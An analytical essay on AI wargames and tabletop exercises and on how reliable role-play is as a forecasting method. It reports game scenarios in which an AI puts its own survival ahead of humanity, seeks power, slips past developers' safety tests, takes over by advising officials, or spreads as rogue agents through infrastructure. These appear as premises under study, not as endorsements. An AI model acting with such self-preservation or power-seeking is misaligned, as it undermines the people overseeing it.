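Since publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project has run sessions that start from the scenario and let players look for endings other than the two in the text. Someone plays the AI in these sessions, which no one does in Intelligence Rising.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, has described playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people around a conference table and a facilitator from the *AI 2027* team. Two people played the US president and chief of staff, and one man represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months of the story. The AI became more capable every round, including at training its own successors.

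Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values. The organizers use dice because they think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the first powerful AIs might or might not share human values. Adler rolled badly. The AI character wasn't evil, but if it had to choose, it would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity.

A dice roll decides whether the AI in one of these sessions is misaligned, so the sessions aren't evidence of how often real training would produce a misaligned AI. The pace of progress in the game also comes from *AI 2027*, so playing the game can't test it. Critics disputed that part of the forecast the most.

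Players can explore how people respond once such an AI exists, but having a human play the AI is a problem here too. Adler points out that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's, so it is little comfort if the humans outwit the AI in a session. A human player may also plot more than a real system would, even one with the same goals, because the player has half an hour to fill and knows the part from films.

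The dice could be useful because they assign the AI's values at random. *AI 2027* has both a race and a misaligned AI in each of its branches, so readers can't separate the effects of the two. If the organizers compared many sessions in which the dice gave the AI good values with many in which they gave it bad ones, and kept the other rules the same, any difference between the groups would come from the AI's values or from chance. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 40 sessions of each kind to reliably tell an 80% rate of disaster from a 50% rate. This would still test only the game, but it would be a better experiment than watching a single session go wrong.

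These sessions can't independently confirm *AI 2027* either. Earlier exercises helped shape the scenario, and the scenario now shapes the exercises.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are much shorter. Ten to 16 people spend two hours on a crisis they have not prepared for. In most of the published sessions, they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president, and the facilitator plays the national security advisor. Rich Girven of RAND describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness." By his count in autumn 2025, RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours.

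*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents are spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

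RAND wrote both turns in advance, so the players' recommendations to the president don't determine what happens next. Nobody wins or loses. This means the exercise can show what people in that position argue about and what they wish they had, but not whether a strategy would work.

Players argued mostly about who was to blame. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter or prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI could spread further. The players realized that they could not do all of these things, since a group that mobilized against China in the first week would have needed China's help in the second.

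Some players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Smith and colleagues are more careful than the Intelligence Rising study about how widespread each concern was. They often say how many of the four groups raised it:

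| What players raised | Groups, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Who carried out the attack | 4 |
| Whether more attacks were coming | 4 |
| Whether the US could shut down vulnerable machines on a wide scale | 4 |
| How to strike back at the rogue AI | 4 |
| The need for international cooperation, including with China | 4 |
| How the public would react | 2 |
| Whether shutdown switches would threaten security or civil rights | 2 |
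| Whether the AI had compromised the communications needed for a response | 1 |

All four groups raising the same subject is not a strong result. If each group had an even chance of raising it, all four would do so one time in 16. The facilitators also asked about some of these subjects directly. Players weren't told who the attacker was and were invited to consider it, so every group could be expected to discuss the question. The groups' incompatible responses are more interesting, because players had to work those out for themselves.

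The last row may be the most useful finding. In the second turn, all four groups recommended a response that required large-scale coordination with companies, allies and the public. Only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the telecommunications network they would use to coordinate. This concern is valid regardless of how many groups raised it. But three groups apparently missed it, and a real committee under the same pressure could too, which is another reason to include it in a plan beforehand.

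Players never settled some disagreements. In two sessions, they argued about what ordinary people should do. Some wanted something like civil defense, in which citizens might destroy potentially dangerous machines. Others objected that crowds could wreck equipment the government needed to end the crisis. Ideas for fighting the AI ranged from cutting off a single infected data center to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

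The four groups differed widely in government experience. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven principals, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One of the twelve players in the third session had government experience, and nine of the rest were junior analysts. All eleven players in the fourth session came from government. RAND's results combine the four sessions. Comparing the officials with the analysts would have been valuable, because many AI exercises use analysts as stand-ins for officials and it isn't clear how well they fill that role.

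RAND's choice of participants and its note-taking also affect the findings. It invited officials whose agencies deal with AI or might be affected by it, and others who had expressed interest in AI or whom its AI experts recommended. An actual Principals Committee would include people who have barely thought about AI. Note-takers recorded both what players asked for and what the discussion implied would be useful, so some of the needs listed are RAND's inferences. Smith and colleagues call the result an initial view and say their list isn't exhaustive. They also made small changes to the scenario between sessions.

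They plan to run the scenario again with changes, such as giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly. This would be a step toward the kind of controlled comparison that SIGNAL made with nuclear weapons. If those players still prepared for war with China, faster attribution would be less useful than the first four groups thought.

### RAND's other scenarios

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercise in the series that deals most directly with a race. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support. RAND ran this scenario six times.

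The players disagreed about whether to race. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Players who emphasized safety would give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. People who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

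This matches the race models fairly well, since in them too racing is more attractive when a small lead decides the contest and when the shared danger is low. But the six runs don't test the models independently, because a player who already wanted to race could have adopted whichever view of AGI supported that choice. In the exercise, unlike in the models, people representing the same government disagreed about how decisive and how dangerous AGI would be, and no one in the room could settle the matter. Whether a real government races may depend on which officials are in the meeting and which of them are more persuasive.

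Predd and colleagues also found that players wanted to know whether the technical claims were true. China's 12-month target might be unrealistic, and the American company had a reason to exaggerate. The United States built missiles in the late 1950s to close a gap that didn't exist, and officials who can't check a rival's AI program could make the same mistake. Players often proposed helping American companies with investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving them access to sensitive or even classified data.

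Later exercises involved races other than the race to AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI helped to design. It causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups rush to get similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better monitoring and early warning for new diseases. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them. Disease monitoring would also help in a natural pandemic, so its value doesn't depend much on how likely the scenario is. The same is true of the lessons from the Dark Winter smallpox exercise.

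RAND has also run such exercises in Europe. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and that governments knew only what the AI developer chose to tell them. They suggest using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information.

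*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) uses observations from five exercises, along with interviews and published research, to consider what businesses and civil society can do when governments act too slowly. Combining these sources is a reasonable way to use exercises, because researchers can take an idea that comes up in play and put it to people who would have to carry it out.

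### Agreement among the programs

The clearest shared finding across the programs is that cooperation is needed but hard to arrange late. The Intelligence Rising facilitators seldom saw it arise without pressure from above. All four Robot Insurgency groups thought a private channel to China, set up before any crisis, would help. In the European exercises, negotiations proved too slow once a crisis had begun. In both endings of *AI 2027*, Washington and Beijing don't reach an agreement until 2028, when their AIs help negotiate it.

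But only some of these exercises include players who can refuse to cooperate on another country's behalf. Everyone in Robot Insurgency plays on the American side, so the players can agree that Chinese help is vital without hearing what China would want in return, or whether it would believe that the United States hadn't built the rogue AI. Intelligence Rising has a Chinese team, so it is better for studying treaties, though the people on that team may know no more than anyone else about how Beijing makes decisions.

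Across the programs, governments also struggled to find out what AI developers had built. RAND's players wanted ways to verify companies' claims, and the teams in Intelligence Rising carried out secret research and spied on one another. This finding depends less on the plot of any one exercise, and people can check it now by looking at what companies must already disclose and to whom.

Some of the agreement comes from the way the designers set up the exercises:

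| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures exercise | Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom people play | American and Chinese governments and companies | Figures with influence over AI, and the AI itself | US officials |
| Where AI progress comes from | A fixed chart of technologies, with dice for research | The pace forecast in *AI 2027* | The written scenario |
| What makes the AI dangerous | A dice roll at the end | A dice roll at the start | The written scenario |

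In all three, AI becomes powerful enough to change world politics during play, and humans may lose control of it. All three also treat China as the main rival or suspect. When players conclude that these issues need urgent attention, they are partly repeating what the designers told them.

The main publications from the three programs have no authors in common, but the people behind them belong to overlapping circles. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project leads the rankings in RAND's forecasting program. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is among the donors RAND lists for Robot Insurgency, and he co-founded the Cambridge center where Avin worked on Intelligence Rising. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings, and nothing in the report suggests otherwise, but shared funders can still affect which exercises get run. Smith and colleagues don't name their players, so outsiders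 can't tell how many had played one of the other games. All three programs recruit from the fairly small group of people who work on AI or national security.

For these reasons, agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among teams that expect different things from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect AI to spread over decades. Designers who share that view could run an exercise with slow progress and an AI that stays under control. If the players still couldn't cooperate until someone forced them to, their difficulty cooperating would be less likely to come from the assumptions that the existing games share.

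## How do a game's rules, roles and referees shape its lesson?

Players of Intelligence Rising often race each other and struggle to cooperate. People in those positions may tend to behave that way, or the rules may have given them little choice. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) treats the project as something that "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. But a game can only validate that alarm if its rules allowed a different outcome. One way to check is to ask, for each pattern the facilitators reported, whether players determined to avoid it could have done so under the rules.

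### The rules of Intelligence Rising

The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* they explain that they couldn't realistically act out the politics of 2050 or 2100, so the big changes had to arrive while today's governments were still recognizable. Fast change also makes the game more dramatic. And if AI does transform the world within a few decades, leaders will need practice at making the decisions. The designers stress the bias toward fast progress in the discussion after every game. These are good reasons to speed up progress in a teaching tool, but because the designers chose the speed, it isn't evidence of how fast AI will progress.

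A small change to a game's dice rules can determine whether players are likely to build transformative AI, even if they make the same choices. According to the game's player slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a die succeeds on a five or a six. Suppose this rule applies to research, a team rolls three dice each turn and needs at least one success, and it must develop five technologies one after another to reach transformative AI. The team then has a 70% chance of success each turn and an 81% chance of reaching transformative AI within eight turns. If only a six counted, those chances would fall to 42% and 21%.

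The designers also set up the game so that technology companies pull ahead of passive governments, and another rule makes it hard for governments to be active. Each team gets two open-ended policy actions per turn, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues say creates an "attention economy." A president who uses both on Taiwan and unemployment has none left for AI companies. Real presidents also have limited attention, but their agencies can write rules about AI while the president handles other issues.

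The rules also create secrecy. All teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others are doing, and the facilitator then resolves the moves all at once. The slides require one of a team's two actions to be public, so the other can be secret. A team that discovers a rival's secret project can't respond until the next turn, and in race models slow detection makes cheating more attractive.

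Victory conditions give teams a reason to try to beat each other, and a single unsafe system can ruin the ending for everyone. Those two rules come close to producing the game's main lesson by themselves, because a good ending requires every team to be careful while the victory conditions tempt them not to be.

| What the designers reported | Rules behind it | How far the rules explain it |
|---|---|---|
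| AI transforms the world within a few turns | Sped-up progress along a fixed chart | Nearly guaranteed |
| Companies outrun passive governments | Companies' built-in advantage; two policy actions per turn | Nearly guaranteed |
| Good endings need cooperation | One unsafe system spoils the ending | Nearly guaranteed |
| Teams keep pursuing more advanced AI | Research effort to allocate every turn | Permitted and encouraged |
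| Teams do secret research and spy | Hidden actions | Permitted and encouraged |
| Losing teams attack | Victory conditions; a score for military power | Permitted |
| Companies side with their own governments | One government and one company from each country | Permitted |
| Players invent products and organizations outside the research system | None | Came from players |
| Heads of rival AI labs form alliances of their own | None, beyond giving each lab head a player | Came from players |

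The first three patterns would have appeared with almost any players, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The designers may still be right about them. Anyone wondering whether companies will outrun governments should ask the designers why they think this will happen, and judge the answer like any other expert opinion.

The patterns that the rules permitted carry some information, because players had alternatives. But the rules made some alternatives easier to see than others. Each team has scores for hard, soft and cyber power, which affect whether its actions succeed. A government that has fallen behind in research but still has a high hard power score can see from its scores that using hard power is its best remaining move. Each country also has one government and one large company, so the obvious alliance is between those two. A game with three American companies would better test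 whether companies resist their own government.

Players' experience with the game also affects the outcome. In one session of Intelligence Rising, an experienced player ran China while others were still learning the rules. China put large resources into secret moves from the first round and gained a powerful cyber advantage, despite bad dice rolls in the first two rounds. This result is some evidence about the effect of practice at the game, but very little evidence about China.

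The last two rows interest me-too copies of the game less than they should interest researchers, since no rule called for either behavior.

 Nobody had to found a new organization in the middle of a game about research budgets, and people did it anyway.

The designers also noticed that agreements on AI safety came more easily when cooperation began early, or when players recognized a common threat such as a serious accident. Such comparisons are more useful than the overall lesson, because groups that cooperated early played by the same rules as those that didn't. But the early cooperators may simply have been friendlier people, and the designers say that friendly players also helped.

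### Plan A and Optimal China

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, took part in two of the AI Futures Project's games, each with a different government that was worried about AI and competent. In the first, which resembled the project's Plan A proposal, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China," China's government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both an AI takeover and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other human players acted roughly as they expected the real governments and companies to act, and the AIs won easily.

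Kwa's explanation is leverage. When the United States proposes a pause, China knows the likely alternative is that the United States wins the race, so it will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. When China proposes one, it has little to offer a country that is ahead and doesn't fear a takeover. In the game, even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. This argument is the most valuable result of the two games, and people can check much of it without playing again, for example by looking at who controls the world's computing power.

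The games are much weaker as a comparison, because the government's caution was not the only thing that changed between them. The person playing the AI draws the AI's goals at random in each game. In Optimal China, the draw produced an AI that sought power within some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehavior, which this AI would have avoided. With a different draw, the same Chinese strategy might have worked.

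Suppose it makes no difference which government is cautious, and humans have an even chance of winning any game. A human win in Plan A and an AI win in Optimal China would then occur together 25% of the time. If humans instead have a 70% chance in the first game and a 30% chance in the second, that pair of results would occur 49% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 2, so someone who gave the two hypotheses equal odds should now put 66% on the second. That is a modest update about how the game works, and it leaves open whether the game resembles the world.

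Daniel Kokotajlo replied that China could have played more boldly, and that he would like to try again with China pressing for a deal early on. He may be right, though the scenario begins only about nine months before superintelligence, which leaves little time to negotiate. But if the humans had lost in Plan A, a supporter of the proposal could have said the same about the American player. After one loss, nobody can tell whether the position was hopeless or badly played. Giving the same position to other strong players would settle this, as it does in chess. It would help if someone outside the AI Futures Project ran the rematch, because the organization has a stake in how its own proposal performs.

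### The same format with chickens

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw to play an adapted version of the *AI 2027* exercise. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* reports that the organizers wanted to test whether the movement's strategies would hold up while AI advanced quickly. The scenario opens in January 2029, with China introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for farming caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. Players had four rounds over three hours and learned after the second that American labs had built AGI.

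Little went well for the animals. The United States banned cultivated meat in the first round. Campaigners in Africa attacked Golden Wing, but consumers cared more about cheap, available chicken. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over its work for animal agriculture. The strike succeeded until AGI made them replaceable and the government ordered the company to fire them. An agreement to pause AI soon collapsed, China began to stockpile food, and by the last turn the players seemed to be heading for a third world war.

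An earlier run of the animal scenario had also ended with the United States and China escalating and animal welfare forgotten. Sentient Futures reports this convergence as a theme. But the organizers had borrowed the format from a story about a race between those two countries, so it may have pushed players toward a clash even when the subject was animals. Both runs would be expected to end this way whether the format caused the clash or great-power rivalry really does crowd out everything else, so the repetition can't distinguish the two explanations. The organizers seem to have had some doubts themselves, since they said that next time they might force more of the players' actions to be about animals instead of the AI race.

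Players also concluded that ordinary campaigning had lost its power, partly because the game gave it no time to work. Public pressure can take years to change a company's policy, so any slow method will look useless in a three-hour game where AGI arrives halfway through. One participant admitted that the people playing the animal organizations were badly underprepared. That lesson is better supported, and the real organizations can act on it whether or not AGI arrives in 2029.

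### When the game starts and who is in it

An event listing, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, describes a session that begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as its best engineers. This start lets players spend their time on the most dangerous period, but it rules out anything that takes longer than the months remaining. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, took nearly a year to negotiate and another ten months to enter into force, even though its negotiators had an earlier treaty to build on. Players who start a few months before superintelligence will find diplomacy too slow. To learn whether governments could have reached an agreement in time, the organizers would have to start the game several years earlier.

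The choice of actors matters as much. *The Endgame*, a game by D. Scott Phoenix for about 40 players, originally included the European Union, but Phoenix dropped it because its players found little to do. In *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*, a game designer who attended a test session suggests that having only two states may presuppose conflict between them. In that session, the United States and China went to war early. Three people played "the public" and, after two rounds of grumbling and being anxious, tried to launch some sort of coup against the US government. Perhaps an anxious public would do that, but the players may have done it because they had had nothing else to do for two rounds.

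Designers also have to decide how many AIs there are. In Optimal China, the five largest AI factions controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. A commenter on Kwa's account expects thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, because the instructions each copy receives will shape its goals. If that is right, a game with only a few AI factions makes it much too easy for AIs to coordinate against humans.

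The designer of the proposed successor to *The Endgame* wants the AI players to start weak and become virtually unstoppable, partly because an even contest from the first turn would be boring. Players would learn the designer's own premise, that AI creeps up on humanity and then suddenly wins.

Giving people a role changes their judgment even when the facts stay the same. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* cites a 1961 experiment in which people given identical data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they played. Players also know some roles much better than others. Most had some idea of what a US president cares about, but many knew little about running a technology company or an AI lab and had to rely on the facilitator's briefing or on what they had read in the news. The *AI 2027* listing recommends the scenario as background reading, so players may arrive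 already knowing its version of events.

Players don't have to live with the outcome of a game, so someone playing a minister can start a war in the last round without having to live through it. A team that breaks a treaty on the final turn also has no later turn in which to suffer for it. Organizers can reduce this second problem by rolling a die after each turn to decide whether the game continues, as Fernández Domingos and Han did in their experiment, but the first problem is harder to fix.

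### The referee

In the AI Futures exercise, a facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. The facilitator also has to decide which outcomes are uncertain and what the odds are. Suppose a treaty needs four contested actions to succeed in a row. If the facilitator gives each a 60% chance, the treaty survives 13% of the time. At 30% each, it survives less than 1% of the time. A facilitator could call either set of odds reasonable, and the players would see only that the treaty failed.

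*The Endgame* left even more to the referee. Players could declare that they were releasing a new model or launching a cyberattack, and no rule limited how much they could do in a turn. One person who played both *The Endgame* and an AI Futures game complained that the referees in both had to improvise quickly, which made it hard to trust their response to a creative plan. In the AI Futures games, an AI can effectively take over by advising everyone who matters, well before it is superhuman at persuasion, but Kwa wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive.

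The best-known dispute over a referee's decisions concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise that cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a fictional country in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans couldn't intercept them. Then he attacked with missiles and small boats, sinking an aircraft carrier and other ships in the simulation, between 16 and 19 in total, depending on the account. The organizers restored the ships and continued the exercise. Van Riper said they later told him to leave his air defenses where the Americans could destroy them and stopped him from firing on aircraft bringing in troops. He gave up his command and complained that they had scripted the exercise.

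The organizers had a good reason to refloat the fleet. Thousands of real troops had come for live drills, and stopping in the first few days would have wasted the trip. Referees in training exercises routinely revive troops who have been "killed". The later restrictions are harder to defend, because the military was also using the exercise to test new ways of fighting. It eventually conceded in its own report that it had constrained the enemy until the ending was scripted. The facilitator of an AI game does something similar on a small scale by blocking an early coup so that the session can last until the evening. This doesn't harm the teaching, as long as nobody later counts that session as one in which the government survived.

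### How much 43 games are worth

If 43 games were independent and 80% of them ended in conflict, the true rate for games of that kind would probably lie within about 12 percentage points of 80%. But the Intelligence Rising games have similar rules and the same small group of senior facilitators, so they are likely to resemble one another. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the games are unrelated and 1 if every game copies the first. The number of independent games that n correlated games are worth is:

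n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nobody has measured the correlation ρ for Intelligence Rising. If it were 0.2, an illustrative value, the 43 games would be equivalent to 43 ÷ (1 + 42 × 0.2) = 43 ÷ 9.4, or about 4.6 independent games, and the margin of error would grow from 12 points to roughly 37. They would be equivalent to about 14 independent games at a correlation of 0.05, and only about two at 0.5.

Repeating the same game adds little evidence. If the correlation between games, ρ, is 0.2, even a thousand games are worth just under five independent ones, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. A few games run by unconnected people using different rules could add more evidence than another hundred of the same.

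This discount applies to people who want to learn about AI races in general. For someone who only wants to know how Intelligence Rising tends to go under its current rules and facilitators, those are part of what they are studying, and 43 games is a decent number. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge center where Avin worked on the game, lists five versions for different audiences, including an online game and an educational board game. If facilitators recorded the endings of each version in the same way, they could start to see how much the rules matter.

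### Games as experiments

Robert Rubel, who taught at the US Naval War College, argued in "The Epistemology of War Gaming" (2006) that people who run games need to separate what they learned about the problem from artifacts of the game's simplifications. Reading the rulebook is one way to do this, but it is more reliable to change one rule and see whether the result changes.

In "Wargame of Drones" (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play through a crisis in which an adversary shot down one of their side's aircraft. The aircraft was a drone in some games and had a crew in others. Teams that lost a drone responded with more restraint. Lin-Greenberg then ran a survey experiment, which supported this result. The teams' arguments also gave him evidence about their reasons, which a survey alone would have captured less well.

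SIGNAL, the game about low-yield nuclear weapons, used the same approach with different trade-offs. Its three players run invented countries. Members of the public can play it online, so the researchers could collect many more games than they could have run in person. But these players know much less about nuclear decisions than Lin-Greenberg's professionals, and professionals are too busy to play hundreds of games.

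In "Wargaming for International Relations Research" (2022), Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider argue that wargames can capture group decisions more realistically than surveys do, but that researchers have to take care over whom they recruit, how they avoid bias and how far they generalize. An AI race experiment that followed this advice might compare the usual rules with a version in which teams can inspect each other's data centers:

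1. The researchers publish both rulebooks and say beforehand what they will count, such as whether any team attacks another before the sixth turn.
2. They assign groups of players to the two versions at random.
3. Facilitators from outside the project run the games, and each of them runs both versions. A facilitator who expects war will then push up the number of attacks in both.
4. Someone who doesn't know which version a group played reads the record and counts the outcomes.

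The third step leaves one problem unsolved, because a facilitator who thinks inspections are useless may rule that they fail, which affects only one version of the game. To prevent this, the researchers would have to set the odds of an inspection finding a hidden project before play begins, or have a separate panel decide whether it does. Larger wargames already use such panels, called white cells, when players might not trust the facilitator to be objective.

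The main obstacle to comparing versions of a game is the time it takes. Telling an 80% rate of disaster from a 50% rate would take about forty sessions of each of two versions. With ten players and four hours per session, that is 3,200 player hours, more than twice the total for all of RAND's Day After AGI exercises by autumn 2025. Testing one decision at a time in a game of an hour or two would take less time. Sharing materials would also help. Sentient Futures published its starting scenario, slides and player instructions, so a skeptical group could rerun the game with, say, India and the EU as major powers and see whether it still ends in war.

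Peter Perla and Ed McGrady, two experienced wargame designers, argue in "Why Wargaming Works" (2011) that much of a wargame's value comes from players experiencing it as a story in which they make the decisions and face the consequences. They think this can change how players think in ways that reading a report can't. Strict experimental controls could spoil that experience. If teams may only choose from a short list of easily counted actions, for example, they can't found an organization that the designers never thought of.

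An experiment would lose some of what makes these games worth playing. But a game can affect its players strongly even when it is unrealistic, so its effect on them is poor evidence about how an AI race would go. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a game in which a bad roll of the dice made the AI put its own survival first. With a better roll, the same game might have taught him something different.

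## Do games and scenarios predict what happens?

The most direct way to test role-play as a forecasting method is to have people act out real conflicts without telling them the outcome, then count how often they reach the real decision. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, ran the main tests of this kind, using conflicts that did not involve AI. (This is not the Armstrong who wrote *Racing to the Precipice*.)

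### Students who acted out real conflicts

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting the decisions in six conflicts. In one, nurses went on strike because management offered them a much smaller raise than it had given junior doctors. In another, Dutch artists wanted more money from the government, and in a third, a steel company's managers disagreed over whether to buy new plants. Participants received a description of a conflict that ended before the decision, and a list of decisions the parties might have made.

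In the two conflicts that Green ran personally, the role-play went like this:

1. Each player read a description of one role, adopted it, and then read about the conflict.
2. The players formed groups with one person in each role. A group in the nurses' dispute had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator.
3. They negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour.
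4. They marked the decision on the list that matched their own.

Most of the players were university students with no special knowledge of the conflict. Other participants, the unaided judges, were also mostly students. They read the same material and picked the most likely decision without role-playing. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, and 21 of them sent predictions. The role-playing groups were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the unaided judges 28%. Random picks from the lists would have been right 27% of the time.

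Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had made predictions about. One was a crisis in 1975, when Iraq and Syria massed troops on their border over the water of the Euphrates. Green also dropped one of the original six, because nobody in it had played the other side. These are the percentages of correct forecasts for the remaining eight:

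| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel plant investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
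| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

When Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate each method would be, the median answers were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players, the reverse of the actual order. Role-playing was even more accurate when several groups were run. The role-players' most common decision matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three of eight for the game theorists. The exception was the artists' protest, in which the government gave in to the artists' demands. Most groups came close to that outcome, but few expected the government to give in completely.

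Imagining the other side's view doesn't seem to be enough to predict how a conflict will turn out. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 undergraduates to think through how each party would see its situation. Across nine conflicts, the naval students' predictions were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates' 33%, compared with 28% for chance. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. The benefit of acting apparently comes from dealing with other people who want something different and answer back.

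This counts against scenarios that one person writes alone, because an author who decides what Washington would do, and then how Beijing would reply, is role thinking. *AI 2027* partly avoided this problem because its team ran tabletop exercises while writing it. Working longer on a forecast may not help much, since the game theorists who spent more time on a conflict were no more accurate than the others.

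### Objections to the experiments

There were hundreds of forecasts but very few conflicts, and all the groups that acted out the same conflict worked from the same description, so their forecasts weren't independent. Green replied in 2005 that the role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. The difference is therefore probably real for conflicts like these, but the calculation doesn't show that it holds for other kinds.

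The researchers also chose the conflicts themselves. They may have picked cases that were interesting because the outcome was hard to guess, which would make unaided judgment look worse than it is. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, checked this by splitting the six original conflicts into easy and hard ones. Role-playing reduced errors by 48% in the easy group and 50% in the hard group. This is good evidence that the difficulty of the cases doesn't explain role-playing's advantage, but the researchers may still have favored conflicts that are easy to act out, with a few clear parties and a decision at the end.

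Armstrong was not a neutral judge of Green's 2002 study, since 119 of its 158 role-play forecasts came from his own earlier research. With the journal editor's permission, he had also told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. But he acknowledged that the experimenters had expected role-playing to do best, and he asked someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), a reply to critics, Green also called for such a replication but maintained that the critics' concerns didn't threaten the conclusion.

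The most important weakness for forecasting is that the researchers listed the possible decisions after the conflict had ended in six of the eight cases. Someone who knows the ending can easily, without meaning to, describe a dispute in a way that makes the ending seem natural. A forecaster facing an unfinished conflict also has to think of the right option before anyone can choose it. This was difficult even with hindsight. When five people compared the lists with what had happened, most of them thought that no option fully matched in three of the eight conflicts.

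### Why advanced AI is a harder case

George Wright, in a 2002 commentary on Green's study, suggested that acting out a conflict may help because it makes people notice that their own experience of conflicts is relevant. The blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016) summarizes his argument. A student playing a union negotiator, for example, already understands wages, strikes and bosses. If his explanation is correct, role-play should work less well for a situation that nobody has experienced, such as negotiating with a rival who may have superintelligence.

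Green's conflicts also ended with a decision, such as the settlement between the nurses and managers, so there was nothing further to predict. In an AI exercise, the players can decide to release a system, but the facilitator has to decide whether it is safe. A group could predict every human choice correctly and still get the wrong ending because the facilitator was wrong about the technology.

Accuracy also falls as the number of decisions grows. If role-players get a single decision right 62% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will get five in a row right only 9% of the time. Using the most common answer from several groups, which is right seven times out of eight, raises that to about 51%. But most AI exercises cover years of decisions, and their organizers rarely run the same starting position ten times.

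Role-play should therefore do best on small AI questions that resemble Green's conflicts. One example is whether a company and a government agency will agree next month on who gets to test a new model. The parties, their interests and most of the options are known, and anyone can check the prediction afterward.

### The Pacific war in the game rooms

Much larger claims come from military history. Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College played out War Plan Orange, the American plan for fighting Japan. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific fleet in the war, told students there in 1960 that so many people had played it in so many ways "that nothing that happened during the War was a surprise." In the usual version of the remark, he excepted only the kamikaze attacks. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, treats the remark as part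 of a myth about the games.

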